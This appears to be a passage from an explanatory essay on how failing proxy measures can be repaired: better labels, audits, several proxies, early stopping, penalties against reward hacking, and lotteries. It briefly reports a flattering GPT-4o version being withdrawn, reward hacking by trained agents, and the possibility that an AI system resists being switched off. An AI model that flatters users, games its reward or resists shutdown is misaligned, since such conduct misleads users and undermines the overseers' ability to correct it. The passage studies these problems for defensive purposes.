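Doctors often judge the severity of knee osteoarthritis, a disease that damages the joint, by giving X-rays a Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. In an American study of 4,172 people, Black patients' knee pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients' (the standard deviation was 16.2). Among patients with the same grade, the gap was still 9.7 points. This seemed to suggest that most of the extra pain came from outside the knee, perhaps from stress.

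The researchers then trained a neural network on 25,049 X-rays to predict the pain that patients reported, rather than the grade a doctor would give. They tested it on 11,320 X-rays from other patients. Among patients with the same predicted pain, the racial gap fell to 6.1 points. The network's score accounted for 43% of the gap, compared with 9% for the doctors' grade. Because the network used only X-rays, much of the unexplained pain probably came from damage that the grade doesn't measure. A network trained to predict the grades would probably have missed that damage too.

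The network's score also predicted pain better than the grade did among patients of the same race, which suggests that the network was not just recognising race from the X-rays and predicting more pain for Black patients. The choice of training patients mattered as well as the label. A network trained without any Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on diverse samples of the same size.

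If surgeons considered operating on knees with both severe pain and severe damage, judging damage by the network's score instead of the grade would raise the share of Black patients' knees that qualify from 11% to 22%. Nobody has tested whether the additional patients would benefit from surgery. The network's score explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade, and the researchers couldn't tell which features of the knee the network relied on.

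This fix works only if someone has recorded the label that is closer to the goal. Here, patients had described their pain in a research survey, where they had little reason to exaggerate. A later network trained on clinic records might learn from less honest answers if patients knew that reporting more pain would get them surgery sooner.

### Correcting a biased label

When the true outcome is too expensive to record for everyone, a small sample may be enough. In the earlier example, one type of patient has a 40% chance of high cost and a 60% chance of high need. If doctors assess 100 of these patients at random and find that 60 have high need, the true share is probably between 50% and 70%, so the hospital should change its answer from "no" to "yes". If the true share were 52%, they would have to assess about 2,400 patients to be equally sure that it was above half. The sample must be random,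 because assessing only people who come to the clinic would leave out many of those whose needs the bills understate. The surrogate index similarly uses outcomes from a separate set of records.

Without such a sample, statisticians can model the error in the label. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, do this for diabetes, where the label is a diagnosis and many people with the disease don't have one. In simplified form, their model gives each person an unobserved severity u and assumes that

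the person has diabetes if u ≥ 0

the person has a diagnosis if u ≥ t

The threshold t is higher for people without health insurance, who have to be sicker before a doctor diagnoses them. Published estimates are that 16% of insured Americans with diabetes are undiagnosed, compared with 29% of uninsured ones, which implies thresholds of about 0.21 and 0.38. Someone with a 10% chance of having a diagnosis then has about a 12% chance of having diabetes if insured, and 14% if uninsured.

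Mikhaeil and colleagues could check their results against blood tests in the survey data. Ordinary regression on diagnoses underestimated everyone's risk, and adding insurance status as an input made its predictions worse, which Zanger-Tishler's theorem shows can happen. Insurance status helped the new model, which used it to correct the label. The new model's risk estimates were about as good as those of a model trained on the true outcomes. Correct classifications rose only from 85.8% to 86.2%, so the main benefit was more accurate risk estimates, especially for uninsured people.

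The diagnoses alone could not have supplied the thresholds, as the arrest example shows. Let β be the link between a neighbourhood and its residents' behaviour, γ the effect of behaviour on arrests, and α the direct effect of policing on arrests. We can estimate only the total, α + βγ, from the arrest records. A total of 0.4 could mean that α is 0.4 and behaviour doesn't vary by neighbourhood, or that α is 0.32, β is 0.2 and γ is 0.4. The records would look the same in both cases, but the best predictions of crime would differ.

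When Mikhaeil and colleagues gave their model the wrong β, its errors again depended on the neighbourhood. They recommend trying a range of values for β to see how much the predictions change. This is honest, but it may show only that nobody knows enough to use the predictions. Correcting for race in this way may also be illegal, because the model has to treat people differently by race.

### Keeping a measure that carries no rewards

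Researchers detected score inflation in Koretz's district and in Texas because pupils also took tests that their teachers had little reason to prepare them for. An education department could check for inflation by giving a sample of pupils an audit test with no consequences for anyone. Changing the questions and the sample each year would make it harder to prepare pupils for the test.

Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, work out when a second label can expose bias in the first. If the second label depends on a person's group only through the goal, and its average differs between groups among people with the same score, then the score must also be misleading about the goal. Obermeyer's comparison of chronic conditions at equal risk scores used this kind of reasoning.

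Finding no gap with a second label is weaker evidence than finding one, because the second label may be too noisy to reveal a gap. It may also share some of the first label's bias, as recorded diagnoses share some of the bias in medical costs.

Mhasawade and colleagues also warn against making a model fairer by the standard of a biased label. For instance, adding patients' race to a cost predictor could make it more accurate for both Black and white patients. But Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients, so their scores would fall and the programme would enrol fewer of them.

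An audit can detect every kind of failure if it measures the part of the goal that the proxy leaves out, but it doesn't repair any of them. It also works only while no rewards or penalties depend on it. If a government fined schools for a large gap between the official test and the audit, schools would prepare pupils for both. Auditors also need to check that pupils are trying, as Koretz's team did.

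### Using several proxies at once

Averaging several proxies reduces random error. Suppose a university has four measures of ability, and each has a correlation of 0.54 with ability. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the four has a correlation of 0.79 with ability. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, perhaps because all four measures reward confident writing, the average has a correlation of only 0.63 with ability. Adding more measures of this kind could not raise it above 0.67.

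When errors are rare but enormous, averaging two measures can be worse than using one. In the earlier example of rare computer faults, the faulty records filled the top 0.1%. If the university averages two such measures with independent faults, about 2 in 1,000 people have an average that is 10 standard deviations too high, and they fill the top 0.2%. Using each person's lower score solves the problem, because both scores are faulty for only one person in a million.

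Using several proxies with suitable weights can also make gaming harder, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's example of tests and homework. Several proxies also omit fewer features than one does, but Neth points out that they can still omit features that nobody knows how to measure.

### Changing the proxy as it wears out

Harvard's cap on A's changed a proxy that had stopped distinguishing between students. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a systematic procedure for changing proxies. For each feature i of the world, they calculate its sensitivity:

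(change in V per unit of feature i) / (change in cost per unit of feature i)

A feature's sensitivity is how much the goal gains from spending slightly more on that feature. The designers include only the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity in the proxy, and the optimiser holds everything else constant. It can therefore move resources only from a feature where they do little good to one where they do a lot. After a while, the designers recalculate the sensitivities and choose a new pair.

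For example, the goal for the recommendation website in the last section is the sum of four features whose squares can add up to at most 100. A feature's sensitivity is therefore higher when its level is lower.

| Features in the proxy | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 8.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 18.0 |
| Revenue and well-being | 5.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 19.7 |
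| Revenue and engagement | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 19.8 |
| Diversity and well-being | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |

The website reaches its best possible state, even though no proxy included more than two features. If revenue and engagement had been the proxy throughout, the goal's value would have ended at 14.1.

Neth objects that designers need a proxy because they lack the information this procedure requires. They must be able to measure every feature, including well-being, because the next proxy might include any of them. They must also know how the goal responds to each feature to calculate the sensitivities, and the optimiser can't reliably hold a feature constant if nobody can measure it.

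### Stopping when things get worse

Neth considers a less demanding approach, in which people optimise the best proxy they have, stop when they start to move away from the goal, and look for a better proxy. To do this, they need to know only whether things are getting better or worse. OpenAI did something similar when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o.

It can be hard to know when a proxy has started to fail. The Chinese pupils' exam results took months to fall after they started using AI. A fall may also have another cause, such as a natural disaster, while the proxy is still doing good. An institution may have legal reasons to keep using a failing proxy, and Neth adds that an AI system might resist being switched off.

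*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that doesn't require measuring the goal. The paper represents an agent's behaviour as a point whose coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The proxy and the goal are directions in this space, with an angle θ between them. At 0° they rank all behaviour identically, and at 90° progress on one implies nothing about progress on the other.

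Training at first moves the point in the proxy's direction. When it reaches the limit of what is possible in the environment, it has to slide along that boundary, where each step raises the proxy by less and may lower the goal. The rule is to stop when

(gain in proxy) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (largest possible gain per unit of distance)

For example, if the designers believe that the angle between the proxy and the goal is at most 30°, they should stop once the proxy rises at less than half its maximum rate, since sin 30° is 0.5. The path is then more than 60° away from the proxy. A goal 30° from the proxy on the other side would be more than 90° from the path, so further training could lower it.

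Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent crosses to reach a reward. The rule always prevented the true reward from rising and then falling, which happened in 19.3% of experiments without it. But stopping early reduced the true reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the environment. In the other four-fifths of experiments, more training would not have lowered the true reward, so stopping early could only lose some of it. The rule is therefore best suited to cases where a fall would be much worse than a missed improvement.

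The rule also still needs information about the goal, because designers need it to set θ. They could estimate the angle by having experts judge a sample of behaviour. If their upper limit on the angle is too low, the rule may stop too late, and in the worst case it gives no protection.

### Staying close to known behaviour

A proxy usually looks reasonable because it follows the goal in ordinary circumstances. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) makes this precise using a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving. A proxy is r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the goal across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Under the paper's definition, reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy leads to worse results on the goal than the base policy does.

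One example is a traffic simulation in which software controls a few cars among many human drivers. The goal is to reduce everyone's total travel time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are closely correlated in normal driving. But when the software maximises average speed, its cars block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moves freely while the drivers behind them wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never block on-ramps, so the correlation in normal traffic doesn't reflect the effect of doing so.

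Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound on how much the goal improves. If G is the gain in the goal over the base policy and P the gain in the proxy, each in standard deviations under the base policy, then

G ≥ (1/r) × (P − √((1 − r²)χ²))

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's situations and actions differ from the base policy's. It is especially large when the new policy often does things the base policy rarely did. Suppose the new policy spends 10% of its time in some situation. If the base policy spent 1% of its time there, χ² is 0.82, and with r = 0.8 the bound guarantees an improvement once the proxy has risen by more than 0.54 standard deviations. If the base policy spent only 0.01% of its time there, χ² is about 100, and the proxy would have to rise by about 6 standard deviations.

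This suggests a penalty on √χ² during training, with a smaller penalty for a more strongly correlated proxy. The usual KL penalty increases much more slowly for rare behaviour, from 0.14 to 0.60 in the same example. It also normally compares only the actions chosen in each situation. A program that controls insulin might save money by giving slightly less than usual at every step, a small change in its actions, but over time the patient's blood sugar could move far outside the healthy range. A penalty that also compares the situations reached would detect this.

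The table shows results on the goal for each penalty at its best strength. Higher is better. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands. For the chatbot, the score from a larger reward model stood in for the goal.

| | Base policy | Proxy without a penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Training on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
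| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

The χ² penalty prevented reward hacking in all four cases. For traffic and insulin, it achieved about 85% of the improvement produced by training on the goal itself, but for the pandemic it achieved only 11%. The chatbot answers one prompt at a time, so penalising actions alone is equivalent to penalising situations and actions together. In that case, the χ² penalty's advantage over the KL penalty was small compared with the variation between runs.

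These results somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the goal to find the best strength for each one. Developers who can't observe the goal would have to estimate r from a sample. The penalty also helps little if the base policy is poor and much better behaviour would look very different. The algorithms in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead optimize for the worst case that fits the assumed correlation. They do better than Laidlaw's method in the worst case but still depend on that assumption.

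### Deciding without optimising

If none of these repairs is good enough, an institution can stop optimising. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that this should be the default when institutions make decisions about people by using machine learning to predict their futures. They examined eight such systems, including Impact Pro and tools that predict crime, job performance and child maltreatment.

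They raise seven objections. Earlier sections covered three of them: the label may not match the goal, people may game the system, and a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. The other four are that systems are often used on people unlike those in their training data, that individual lives are hard to predict, that errors fall unequally on different groups, and that people can't easily challenge a decision. For example, the company Epic reported that its tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, would rank a patient who developed it above one who didn't 76% to 83% of the time. A later study found that it did so 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

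Wang and colleagues found some evidence for every objection in every system, though much of it is indirect. For a life insurance tool called Velogica, all seven findings rest on partial or circumstantial evidence. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to show that a system is justified before anyone uses it, but accept that a system may be legitimate if the stakes are low, as with travel advertisements, or if every alternative would cause other serious harm.

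One alternative they suggest is a partial lottery, in which everyone above a minimum standard has an equal chance. In the earlier example with grades, a lottery among the top tenth would lose nearly half the benefit of admitting only the top 0.1%. But where the measure had rare faults, the lottery would be far better than such strict selection. A lottery also removes any reward for raising one's score beyond the minimum, though people just below the minimum can still gain by gaming the measure.

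People rely on proxies too. An admissions tutor reading an essay judges ability from its polish and confidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is often inconsistent and biased, and that interest groups can influence fixed rules. In the knee-pain study, the faulty measure was one that doctors themselves used. Outsiders can at least criticise an algorithm's written label, whereas they may be unable to reconstruct a doctor's or judge's reasons.

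Abandoning algorithms doesn't get rid of proxies, but this doesn't show that optimising them is safe. A national program can repeat the same mistake millions of times, whereas an admissions tutor's mistakes affect only one university's applicants. A fair test would compare the algorithm, human judgement, and a simple rule or lottery on a sample of cases where someone has measured the goal.

### Which repairs address which failures

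In this table, "reduces" means a repair can make the problem smaller, and "reveals" means it can only detect the problem. "Sometimes" means the effect depends heavily on the case, and a dash means the repair gives little direct help.

| Repair | Biased from the start | Selection favours errors | Effort moves to the proxy | People manipulate the proxy | Changing the proxy doesn't change the goal |
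|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer label | Reduces | Sometimes | Sometimes | – | Sometimes |
| Corrected label | Reduces | – | – | – | – |
| Audit measure | Reveals | Reveals | Reveals | Reveals | Reveals |
| Several proxies | Sometimes | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Sometimes |
| Changing the proxy | Sometimes | – | Reduces | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Stopping early | – | Reduces | Reduces | Sometimes | Reduces |
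| Penalty for unusual behaviour | – | Reduces | Reduces | – | Sometimes |
| Partial lottery | – | Reduces | Reduces | Sometimes | – |
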